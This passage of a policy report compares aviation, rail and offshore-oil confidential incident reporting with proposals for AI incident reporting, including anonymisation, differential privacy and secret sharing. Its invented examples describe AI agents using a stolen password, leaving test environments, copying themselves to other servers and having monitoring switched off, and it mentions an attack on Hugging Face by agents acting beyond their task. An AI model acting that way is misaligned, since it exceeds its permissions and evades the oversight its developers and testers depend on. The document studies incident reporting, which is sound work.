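ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million and says that monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest, and controllers sent 266.

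Most reports now reach NASA indirectly. In NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew its permission to collect the data, the agency expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines will forward 107,100 from their own reporting schemes. For about 85% of reports, then, the employer had the information first. NASA can still keep those reporters' names from the FAA and the public, but it cannot keep them from an employer that already has them. (Airlines also pool operating data through a separate contractor.)

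The FAA states in its 2021 circular that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is one of the two agencies responsible, and a leak could go unnoticed. But a pilot punished because of an ASRS report would have strong reason to complain, as would the union, which had distrusted the original programme from the start. After some fifty years and two million reports, the lack of a known case is good evidence that the design protects people. It is weaker evidence that the design would protect companies, because exposing one pilot's lapse harms an airline less than exposing a dangerous test result would harm an AI developer.

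### What the reports can prove

Nobody can use ASRS to calculate how often anything happens, because people choose whether to report. The number of reports rises when more people hear of the system or when another airline starts forwarding its files. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show whether the remaining flights were safer. NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample, "although they are sometimes treated as such". NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that the agency does not verify them.

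Defenders of the system reply that its purpose is to explain why incidents happen rather than to measure how often. Reynard argues that accident investigators can usually establish what happened but have much more trouble establishing why, because the pilots may be dead or afraid of a lawsuit. A pilot who has survived a near miss can explain what he misheard and what he expected to hear. Reporters admitted to human error in more than 70% of the reports ASRS received in its first nineteen years. Reynard thinks mandatory schemes may collect more reports, but that people fill in the boxes and volunteer little. A single account like Accascina's is enough to show that two overlapping radio calls can make an instruction to stay out sound like permission to enter, even if nobody knows how often it happens.

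Pilots also file partly to protect themselves. A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, objected that ASRS works because pilots who report get limited immunity, and doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same protection. Reynard lists two motives for reporting, with personal protection first and the wish to make flying safer second. The immunity probably also affects what people report, since it helps a pilot who has broken a rule where a controller could see it far more than one who noticed a badly designed switch.

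A report filed for selfish reasons can still be accurate. The FAA may not use the narrative, and the waiver depends on the report's date rather than its content, so the pilot gains little by slanting it. Flores's other point, that an AI regulator often has no independent view of what a model did, is harder to answer. Controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report from the pilot, which gives the pilot a reason to file, but a waiver of penalties gives little incentive to a company that expects nobody to find out. Accascina replied that SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incident reports that he had compared with ASRS, would at least give companies a common system of record.

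The evidence that ASRS has reduced accidents is thin. NASA says the number of accidents it has prevented is unknowable. Reynard agrees that nobody can document a non-event, but still thinks it reasonable to assert that the system has saved lives. Even so, a researcher could in principle compare accident rates before and after similar systems were set up in Britain in 1982 and Canada in 1985. The result would be uncertain, because crashes are rare and aircraft, training and air traffic control were all improving over the same years.

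There is better evidence that people respond to the alerts. Charles Billings, one of the NASA founders of ASRS, wrote that in its first quarter the staff produced 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports. Recipients answered 108 of the bulletins, and action was under way on 70. Alerts have since fallen from about one for every 11 reports to about one for every 600, based on NASA's figures for 2014 to 2023, which total roughly 928,000 reports and 1,556 alerts. Bulk forwarding by airlines probably explains some of the change, since it brings in many routine reports.

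NASA also credits ASRS with a part in larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another. These claims are plausible, because the reports supplied examples of the problems that the reforms addressed. But they are NASA's claims about its own programme, and other evidence also supported the reforms. The FAA asked ASRS staff for only 58 custom searches of the database between 2014 and 2023, fewer than six a year, though anyone at the agency could also search the public version.

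In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Reporting systems had already collected an average of more than 18 accounts a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, and these described problems consistent with the accident (NTSB, 2026). ASRS was one of six systems the investigators reviewed, which differed in whether they removed names and in who could see the data. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations.

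The 1974 warning stayed inside one airline, but fifty years later the regulator had plenty of data. One board member told the hearing that the FAA's air traffic organisation did not seem to be "doing anything with it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The board also heard that the organisation's staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. Keeping reports outside the FAA can protect a controller who decides to report anyway, but it does not force the FAA to study patterns in them. NASA might be more effective if it could publish which alerts had gone unanswered, and it could do this without naming any reporter.

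### The railways copy the design

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, took the same approach with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a trial in 2007 and became a regular programme in 2014 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). Railway workers report unsafe events and conditions in confidence, and the FRA funds the system. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports at first, and NASA receives them now.

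The railways added a step that ASRS lacks. De-identified reports go to a peer review team drawn from unions, management and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which looks for the underlying cause and proposes a remedy. The programme then tracks the change and tells employees the result. The FRA regarded confidential reporting and this joint analysis as the programme's most innovative features for the industry. Warnings therefore reach people who know the site and can get the problem fixed. Those people may also know who was on shift, so removing a name protects a railway worker less than it protects one pilot among many thousands.

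Halfway through its evaluation of the trial, the FRA reported that derailments had decreased at one C3RS site. Derailments are a much firmer measure of safety than a count of alerts. But this was only one site, and managers who volunteer for such a trial may also be improving safety in other ways. Vantuono's *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified* reports that a later evaluation, which ran from September 2022 to June 2024, found both strengths and weaknesses and suggested changes to help the programme last.

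Recruiting companies has been harder than running the system. Only 23 of about 800 US railways had joined. Two large freight companies, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, hosted early trial sites alongside Amtrak and New Jersey Transit. Yet in July 2026, twelve years after making C3RS a regular programme, the FRA was still publishing an evaluation of a pilot at a Class I railway, the category for the largest companies. The evaluators drew on the railway's safety managers, peer review team members and documents. They studied how the pilot was set up, so their work does not show whether it made the railway safer.

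Take-up has probably been slow partly because a railway has to agree before its workers can use the system. A pilot can send a report to NASA without the airline's consent, and the regulator makes the promise not to punish. Under C3RS, each company signs an agreement with the FRA that also protects the reporter from discipline at work. The company gives up some control over its staff and lets the regulator help examine its mistakes. An AI scheme that depended on each developer's signature would face the same obstacle, and a single refusal could remove a large share of the evidence.

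Low participation also makes each railway report expensive. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year and estimates that contracts for processing reports cost roughly $3 million each for the aviation and railway systems, or about $24 per aviation report and $750 per railway report.

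## A research contractor holds airlines' data and shows the regulator totals

Pilots can report to NASA only what they noticed. An aircraft's flight recorder also captures what the crew missed or forgot, but the recording belongs to the airline. An airline that gave its recordings to the FAA would give its regulator evidence of its mistakes, and few airlines would want competitors to have the recordings. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to pool this data without exposing any one company. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the data and has since started an exchange for AI incidents. The FAA pays for the programme, according to the National Business Aviation Association's article *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017).

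Airlines have joined in far greater numbers than railways joined C3RS. MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years Advancing Aviation Safety* reports that 46 airlines take part and that they fly over 99% of US airline operations. MITRE's analysts can use recordings from more than 32 million flights, hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, and the FAA's radar data.

### Who controls what

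Each airline owns the data it submits, and no other participant can open it directly, according to ASIAS's *About* page. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the rest with radar and weather records to reconstruct what happened on a flight.

MITRE shares decisions about what to study with government and industry. An executive board of their representatives authorised the analyses, and that board has since become the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which has one chair from industry and one from the FAA. When analysts suspect a problem that affects many operators, a working group assesses it first and a second team decides whether to take it further. Safety teams of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials then work out voluntary remedies. The companies that would pay for a remedy therefore have a say in whether the problem is studied.

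The FAA gets totals, rates and de-identified summaries from the pool. It also owns the radar data and the controllers' reports, and its staff sit with managers and union representatives on the committees that review crews' reports at each airline. So the firewall at MITRE mainly keeps the FAA from seeing the flight recordings.

An airline sees even less of its rivals' data. An online portal compares its figures with a de-identified norm, so it might learn that its crews get twice as many collision alarms as usual at some airport, but not which competitors get fewer. An average of 45 airlines reveals little about any one of them. If the average covered only four AI developers, each could use its own figure to work out the mean of its three rivals.

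The agreements limit the use of ASIAS data to finding, tracking and reducing safety problems across the system, and rule out punitive use. Crews' reports have separate protection. Once a review committee accepts a report, nobody may base discipline on it, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification.

The restrictions apply even to the NTSB, which cannot punish anyone. Under a 2012 memorandum, the NTSB may request ASIAS information only about specific airline accidents. It needs the executive board's approval for each request and again before publishing anything it receives.

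### From a cockpit alarm to a benchmark

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes close, TCAS warns the crew with a "traffic advisory". If the two keep converging, it issues a "resolution advisory", which tells the pilot to climb or descend.

When a pilot approaching Reagan National airport gets a resolution advisory, the flight recorder stores it, and the airline's safety staff find it when they process the recording. The airline sends the data to MITRE, which removes the identifying details, adds up the advisories from all participating airlines, and divides by the number of flights. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the January 2025 collision, gives the resulting rate near Reagan from February 2020 to February 2025 as 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The airport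 ranked 114th of the 257 tracked, so an airline's safety manager who saw only this benchmark would have had little reason to worry.

But the benchmark left out the most dangerous part of the approach, because TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, to avoid too many false alarms near the ground. A helicopter that passed just beneath a landing airliner at that height was therefore not counted in the rate. Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for safety analysis. The rate also combined alarms set off by all kinds of aircraft. Separate figures show that helicopters set off 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories between 2021 and 2024.

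The safety change in this example came from identifying the other aircraft. Receivers on the ground can also pick up resolution advisories, and they logged 366 within ten nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Analysts confidently identified an intruding aircraft in 123 of them. They found 56 helicopters, nearly all of which belonged to police or medical operators. Most helicopter operators did not know they were triggering the advisories. The NTSB reports that one changed its procedures when it found out. It could not have found out from the benchmark, which is designed not to identify anyone.

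There is little evidence that ASIAS has prevented accidents. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) quotes a former head of the FAA saying that the programme had "directly contributed" to the US safety record. It also cites an 83% fall in the risk of death on domestic commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, which it attributes to better technology, regulation and programmes such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. ASIAS existed for only the last 15 months of that period, so it can have contributed little to the fall.

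### What the data had shown near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route, hit PSA Airlines flight 5342, which was approaching runway 33. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier. They got no resolution advisory because they were already too low.

The table shows what the main data systems held about encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The rows cover different periods, and some events probably appear in several rows, so the counts can't be added together to give a total.

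| Records | Holder | Who else had access | Encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crews' reports | Airlines | Review committees, ASIAS | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA | ASIAS | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA | ASIAS | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Reports to NASA | NASA | The public, after de-identification | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 |
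| Flight recordings | Airlines | ASIAS | 78 resolution advisories, 2021 to 2024 |
| Radar data | FAA | ASIAS | 15,214 within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | Nobody | None, October 2019 to February 2025 |

Some of the 15,214 encounters in the radar data may have been legal. Aircraft may pass that close if a pilot can see the other one and accepts responsibility for avoiding it, and radar does not show whether that happened. The encounters amounted to 1.6% of commercial operations at the airport, but in 85 of them the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", which made airports hard to compare. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the early estimates ASIAS gave investigators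 conflicted with later ones.

ASIAS supplied the radar count in the days and weeks after the crash. Its analysts had access to the underlying data beforehand but were not actively monitoring it. They had used resolution advisories to identify some risk near bridges north and south of the airport, but the 900-foot cut-off prevented them from seeing the same risk closer to the runway.

### Why nobody acted

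PSA reviewed ASIAS data every month, but the figures were three to six months old when they appeared. PSA had no access to the radar measurements and found no sign of a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The pilots' and controllers' unions, which helped review safety reports, found none either.

The Army knew less. It did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data for safety, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded the work. The pilots of the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 in the 13 months before the accident had gone above the altitude limit at some point.

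The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data and had software, developed with MITRE, that ranked encounters by risk. The software flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers' judgements were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule. The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events. Reviewers who work this way will tend to pass a dangerous arrangement if it is legal. In 2022 the FAA had introduced a deeper form of analysis to look for patterns, but it withdrew this for revision after three months.

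The airport's tower controllers had spotted the problem without any pooled data. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later crash, they formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. Members recalled that the FAA gave them no explanation for not adopting the idea. They also asked for warnings of "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

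Anyone could also have worked out the danger from published charts. A helicopter at the 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The FAA's rules required a review of the helicopter chart every year, but the agency could not produce a record of one. The FAA removed the section of Route 4 on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash.

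The main fault was therefore the FAA's as decision-maker, not MITRE's custody of the airlines' data. The FAA could have closed the route based on its own radar data and controllers' warnings. The obstacle was not technical, as the FAA has since used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports.

Restricted access still made the danger easier to miss. The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of it hindered both government and industry. The clearest example is the NTSB itself, which under the 2012 memorandum could not ask ASIAS about close calls at Reagan until an airliner had crashed. If the NTSB had been able to request and publish the radar count in 2023, the FAA might have found it harder to ignore the controllers. MITRE's analysts also had not been told to watch this measure, and a custodian that studies only what a board authorises can easily overlook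 something the board has not thought of.

The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. A U.S. House bill, *HR 7613* (2026), has sections on both close encounters and notification. The FAA could build the database from radar data it already owns, so airlines could keep their recordings confidential.

### The order of October 2026

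On 28 October 2026 the FAA published an order that shields information given to the USAST from Freedom of Information Act requests. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether companies carried out recommended improvements, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The protection applies to what participants outside the FAA submit voluntarily, and it can last indefinitely.

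The order excludes information that involves possible crime, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and some other misconduct. The August 2025 draft, the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)*, also excluded reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That phrase could describe many honest mistakes, so a company would struggle to predict which of its reports were protected. The FAA may also release de-identified or aggregated information to explain changes in its rules or to share safety findings.

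The order is based on a 2001 regulation, which lets the FAA shield information only if it finds, among other things, that people provide it voluntarily and that disclosure would discourage them from doing so. In the draft, the FAA argued that companies would be reluctant to share sensitive information if it might become public, that early reports may be incomplete or unreliable, and that others might use them for purposes other than safety. NATA, an association of aviation businesses, backed the proposal in *FAA Seeks Comments on Proposed Order to Protect Safety-Critical Information* (2025).

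The argument for openness is that secrecy also protects officials and companies that ignore a warning. Under the draft, information about a safety issue stayed confidential until the USAST validated the issue and approved the information's release. If the team took no action, the public might never learn that someone had raised the issue. The draft also kept confidential which companies had adopted a remedy. Since the remedies are voluntary, passengers would have no way to find out which airlines had declined one.

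The Reagan case supports this objection only in part. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 worked for the FAA, and the order covers only submissions from outside the agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the order also does not cover information that the FAA obtains by another means, so it should not affect the radar data. The order would have applied if an airline or a helicopter operator had taken the same warning to the USAST.

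The FAA's case is strongest for early reports. An airline that suspects a fault in its own procedures may well keep quiet if a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer could soon request the file. But the draft gave no example of a company withholding information for this reason, and ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024 without the order. The 2001 regulation already protected crews' reports, which may have helped. The case is weaker for records of who adopted a remedy, because by then the USAST has assessed the problem and the reports are no longer preliminary. The FAA replies that it needs those records to learn whether remedies work, and that companies can refuse to supply them.

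Publishing aggregate figures could partly address both concerns. The FAA could report how many issues the USAST received each year, how many it left unresolved, and what share of airlines adopted each remedy, without naming any company. The order allows the FAA to release such figures but, according to Ryan, does not require it to.

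## A statistical office holds offshore oil reports, and small numbers weaken anonymity

US offshore oil companies send their safety reports to a government statistical office, a type of agency that routinely publishes totals and keeps the names behind them secret. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed to stop the oil. In August 2013 the offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), agreed with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) to create SafeOCS, a confidential system for reporting near misses. BSEE sponsors the system, and BTS, which cannot fine anyone, runs it. MarineLink's *Maritime Accidents & Confidential near-miss Reporting* compares BTS's job to the one NASA does for the FAA.

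The system took reports from both individual workers and companies when it opened in May 2015. Only companies report now, according to an overview by SafeOCS. Since 2016 they have had to report failures of blowout preventers and other well-control equipment, and they must also report failures of certain safety valves. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026) confirms that near-miss reports remain voluntary. Taking reports only from companies makes the source of a report harder to hide, because thousands of people work offshore but only 22 companies had active rigs in 2023.

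### Who receives what

If a seal leaks while a crew is testing a blowout preventer, the operator (the company in charge of the well) has 30 days to notify BTS and 120 days to investigate the cause. It must also tell the manufacturer. BTS staff check the report with the help of outside engineers, who do not examine the broken part or interview the crew.

BTS then emails BSEE the date, the company's name and a reference number, to show that the company has complied. According to SafeOCS's *FAQs*, BTS gives BSEE details of the failure only in combined form, through annual reports and public online charts. With NASA's alerts, by contrast, the FAA learns of the hazard but not who reported it.

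The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and reauthorised in 2018, protects the reports. A statistical agency that promises confidentiality under this law may use the information only for statistical purposes, which means describing a group rather than acting on any one member. BTS may not disclose a company's identifiable data for any other purpose without the company's informed consent. Courts cannot demand the reports or admit them as evidence, and neither other agencies nor people filing freedom of information requests can obtain them. A BTS employee or contractor who releases identifiable data commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. SafeOCS also tells companies in the near-miss programme that nobody may use their raw data to take action against them or to write regulations.

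This protection is firmer than what pilots have, which depends partly on a circular without the force of law, but it is also less flexible. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. By SafeOCS's account of the law, a BTS analyst who noticed that one operator's equipment was dangerous could not name that operator to the authorities unless it agreed. This restriction is workable offshore because operators must report serious incidents to BSEE immediately through a separate channel. An AI custodian under the same law would also need a separate channel for emergencies.

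### Who reports

In 2017, the first full year of compulsory reporting, 18 of 25 active operators reported a failure, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. In 2023, only nine of 22 did, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). From 2017 to 2023, 23 of 43 operators reported at least one failure, and those 23 accounted for 94% of drilling activity.

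Part of the decline probably reflects a real drop in failures. Operators reported 337 failures in 2023, against an average of 795 a year since 2017, although drilling activity was at its highest level of the period. But some operators did not report all their failures. BTS can tell because operators also send BSEE a weekly report on every active well, and BSEE shares these reports with BTS. Some of them mention a "stack pull", in which a crew unexpectedly has to take a blowout preventer out of service for repair. From 2019 to 2023, BTS found 51 stack pulls in the weekly reports that operators had not reported to SafeOCS.

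Most of the missing reports concerned blowout preventers that sit above the water. In 2023 operators reported three stack pulls of this type, and BTS found six more. BTS suggests that staffing explains the gap. Rigs with underwater preventers have full-time engineers to maintain them, while on other rigs the drill crew and a mechanic do this work on top of their usual duties, and the two groups report differently. Fear of disclosure is unlikely to be the main reason, because the legal protection is so strong.

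The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) likewise found that the industry and BSEE had improved their data since 2010, but that companies' reporting and sharing were still incomplete. BTS could measure part of this gap only because BSEE had a second set of records. An AI custodian would have no second set to check against unless developers also had to send somebody a routine log of their tests.

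### Leaking valves and the wrong water

In 2018 operators began reporting an unusual kind of leak in the valves that control blowout preventers. The seal plates in these valves are made of tungsten carbide held together with nickel, and the nickel was dissolving. Companies' own analyses of the failures found that crews had mixed the control fluid with demineralised water, which drew the nickel out of the plates. The remedy was to put minerals back into the water.

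BTS attributes 192 failures to this problem: 4 in 2018, 45 in 2019, 97 in 2020, 24 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 2 in 2023. BSEE issued a safety alert advising operators to harden their water in June 2022, after most of the fall in failures. BTS had already described the problem and its remedy in its annual report on 2020, so the confidential reports may have helped. But operators also had to report each failure to the manufacturer, and manufacturers could have warned their customers without BTS.

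### The regulator asks for the reports

In September 2022, BSEE proposed requiring operators to send failure data directly to it instead of to a third party (BSEE, 2022). It argued that the annual reports arrived too late for it to address failures promptly. Direct reports would also let it identify companies that had more failures than average, possibly because of poor maintenance.

Adamek (2022), in *Response to the proposed 2023 Well Control Rule*, objected that the system depended on trust created by CIPSEA, and that BSEE could already use inspections, daily and weekly well reports and BTS's online charts. Adamek is a retired industry engineer who reviews reports for SafeOCS, so he is not neutral. Seven oil trade groups (API, IADC, NOIA, IPAA, OOC, EWTC and USOGA, 2022) also disagreed with changes to the rule's section on failure reports.

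BSEE was right about the delay. Adamek quotes the annual report on 2020 as counting 29 cases of nickel leaching. BTS revises its figures as companies send more information, and its count for 2020 is now 97, so the first report included less than a third of the cases now known. BSEE's wish to single out companies is reasonable for an inspector, but CIPSEA exists to prevent that. BSEE could count each company's reports from the emails, but without the contents it could not tell whether a company with many reports had a badly maintained rig or was diligently reporting every small leak.

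The final rule of 2023 requires operators to report failures to both a designated third party and BSEE, the offshore regulator. BTS, the statistical office, still keeps its own copies confidential, but CIPSEA does not protect a report sent directly to BSEE, and a journalist or competitor might obtain it through a freedom of information request. In early 2026 BSEE proposed to clarify the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on industry, and it expects the change to cut duplicate submissions. SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) still instructs operators to send their reports to BTS and describes identifiable data as protected from BSEE. Under a similar scheme for AI, the law would protect the custodian's copy of a report, but a regulator could still order the developer to supply the same facts.

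### Putting names back

BTS warns its staff that location, equipment or a link between two files can identify a company as surely as its name. This is hard to avoid even in BTS's own publications. Its annual reports count one failure in 2017 that let more than a barrel of fluid escape from a well, without naming the operator. In his comment on the proposed rule, Adamek compared that count with BSEE's public investigation of a leak at a Shell well on 7 June 2017. He revealed no secret, because Shell had reported the leak to BSEE immediately and BSEE had published its findings. But readers could now connect any further detail BTS published about that failure to Shell.

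A chart in the 2023 report raises a similar problem. BTS identifies the larger operators by number instead of name and shows each one's share of reported failures, drilling days and active wells. Operators two and three did about the same amount of drilling but reported very different numbers of failures. BTS calculated the drilling days from weekly well reports that BSEE holds. According to Adamek, the public can also see these reports after BSEE removes proprietary information. A reader who could add up each company's days from them might match the operators' numbers to names and learn which company reported more failures for its size. BTS analysts point out that such a difference could reflect different equipment, worse maintenance or a rival's failure to report.

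### Six developers

The problem is worse with fewer companies. In an invented case, six frontier developers, A to F, send incident reports to a statistical office. The office removes the developer's name from one report and publishes this: "In the week before a model's release in March, an agent under test used a stolen password to enter a cloud account belonging to the outside firm that ran the test."

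Anyone can look up release dates. If only A, C and E released a model in March, the date narrows the candidates to three. If, among those three, only C's published test results mention an outside firm, the second detail identifies C.

More than 800,000 people hold US pilot certificates. Two details that narrowed this group just as sharply, first by half and then by two-thirds, would still leave over 130,000 pilots. A real report to NASA might mention a small airport on a particular evening, which would narrow the group much further, so NASA also has to remove details. But it can keep far more of the story without letting a reader guess the name.

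Statisticians measure this protection with *k-anonymity*. A set of records is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on every detail a reader could check elsewhere. The usual definition counts records, but here the office should count companies, because five matching reports from the same developer would not hide who filed them. The invented report has k = 3 with the date alone and k = 1 with both details. With six developers, a rule of k = 3 would let the office publish only checkable details that fit at least half the industry.

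The office could restore some anonymity by changing "March" to "2026", but then a rival could not tell whether the fault came before or after a known repair. It could leave out the testing firm, but then the firm's other clients would miss the warning. Even when the office applies k-anonymity properly, it doesn't hide a fact that every member of a group shares. If A, C and E had all suffered the same break-in, a reader would learn that C had one without working out which report was C's.

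Tables of totals need protection too, so statistical offices use *cell suppression*, leaving out any figure that comes from too few contributors. For example, if the six developers filed 40 reports in a year, the office could hide every row with fewer than three companies.

| Type of incident (invented figures) | Reports | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring failed or was switched off | 18 | 5 |
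| Agent left its test environment | 12 | 4 |
| Agent sent data to the wrong person | 8 | 3 |
| Agent copied itself to another server | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 6 |

The office must hide the last row. But a reader can subtract 18, 12 and 8 from 40 to get the missing 2, so the office has to hide a second row, probably the 8. Readers then know only that the two hidden types add up to 10. They can't see how a quarter of the reports divide between those types, including the two reports that would probably worry them most. California, which plans to publish its AI incident reports only in aggregate, will have to make the same choices.

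Even from the rows that remain, the companies in them may learn more than the public does. If developer B filed nine of the 12 reports in the second row, it would know that each of the other three companies in that row had filed exactly one. An office has to check for such inferences before it publishes anything.

### Adding random noise

Instead of hiding a figure, an office can publish a slightly wrong one. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one contributor. The office adds random noise, so that whatever figure it publishes would have been nearly as likely without that contributor's data. Formally, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ by one contributor, and any set S of possible results,

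Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S].

The office chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A reader who was 50% sure that a particular incident was in the data could end up at most 73% sure.

For a simple count, the office can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the largest change that one contributor could make to the count, divided by ε. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 times the scale. A single incident can change the count by one, so to hide one incident with ε = 1, the office would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

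The noise that hides one incident would give no real protection to a developer with ten, because the probabilities could then differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To hide all the incidents from a developer with up to ten, the office needs ten times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 14.

| True count | Typical error when hiding one incident | Typical error when hiding a company with up to ten |
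|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 (47%) | 14 (471%) |
| 40 | 1.4 (3.5%) | 14 (35%) |
| 3,000 | 1.4 (0.05%) | 14 (0.5%) |

Even with the heavier noise, a count of 3,000 is accurate enough to use, but a count of 3 is useless because the published figure would be off by more than three about 74% of the time and would often be negative. Aviation figures can therefore remain usable with noise that would make AI figures useless. A typical pilot contributes one or two reports to a very large total, while one developer might account for a third of a very small one.

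Repeated publication makes this worse. If the office published a new noisy total every month with ε = 1, a reader could combine the twelve results, and a developer that reported every month would end the year with a combined ε of 12. The simplest way to keep the year's total at 1 is to use ε = 1/12 each month, which makes the noise twelve times as large. If each of six developers could contribute up to ten incidents a month, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 170, while the true monthly total could not exceed 60.

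### A total without a custodian

Companies can also compute a total without giving anyone their own figures. In *secret sharing*, each company splits its figure into random-looking pieces and gives them to different participants. Say developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. Each picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of their sum equal its true figure. A picks 62 and 85, then chooses 57, which brings the sum to 204. A keeps 62 and sends 85 to B and 57 to C.

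| Source of the pieces | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 85 | 57 | 4 |
| B | 31 | 48 | 28 | 7 |
| C | 90 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 83 | 38 | 92 | 13 |

Each developer adds up the column it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums, 83, 38 and 92, add up to 213, and the last two digits, 13, are the correct total. B has seen one piece of A's figure, the number 85, which would have been just as likely if A had had 0 incidents or 50.

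The method protects the inputs, but the total can still reveal them. If only A and B took part, the total would be 11, and A could subtract its own 4 to get B's 7. With three developers, A learns that B and C had 9 between them, and A and B could work out C's figure if they shared their own. With six, a developer's exact figure is safe unless the other five cooperate or the group publishes a second total without it. If F leaves after one quarter and the others recompute that quarter's total, the difference between the two totals is F's figure. The developers could add differential privacy noise to the total to prevent this, though that would make it less accurate, as already described.

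Secret sharing would suit developers that don't trust any custodian, but it works only for numerical questions that somebody has thought of beforehand. Because no custodian holds the reports, nobody can phone an engineer or reread the evidence when a second incident casts doubt on how the first was understood.

### What a total leaves out

BTS could publish the lesson about demineralised water without naming a company, because the fault, its cause and the remedy were all technical. AI incidents can yield similar lessons. An office could safely report that monitoring had failed in a third of all incidents, or that several developers' test environments had the same opening to the internet. If developers closed that opening, the next year's totals would show whether such escapes had become rarer, provided there were enough to count.

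Somebody had to read the companies' failure analyses to connect the leaks to the water, because a count of leaking valves would not have revealed the cause. Even with access to the full reports, BTS often lacks evidence of what caused a failure. Operators blamed wear and tear for 63% of failures in above-water preventers from 2017 to 2023, but BTS found that their reports did not always support that explanation. Some operators listed "continue testing and monitoring" as the lesson they had learned.

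For AI, the raw transcript matters most when people disagree about why a model did something. The attack on Hugging Face could have been counted in a total as one break-in, with no record that many of the agents knew it was outside their task. A transcript is also necessary when an incident fits none of the categories on the form. BTS has revised its blowout preventer form at least twice since the start of 2025, changing the lists of answers each time, and the parts of a blowout preventer change much more slowly than what AI agents can do.

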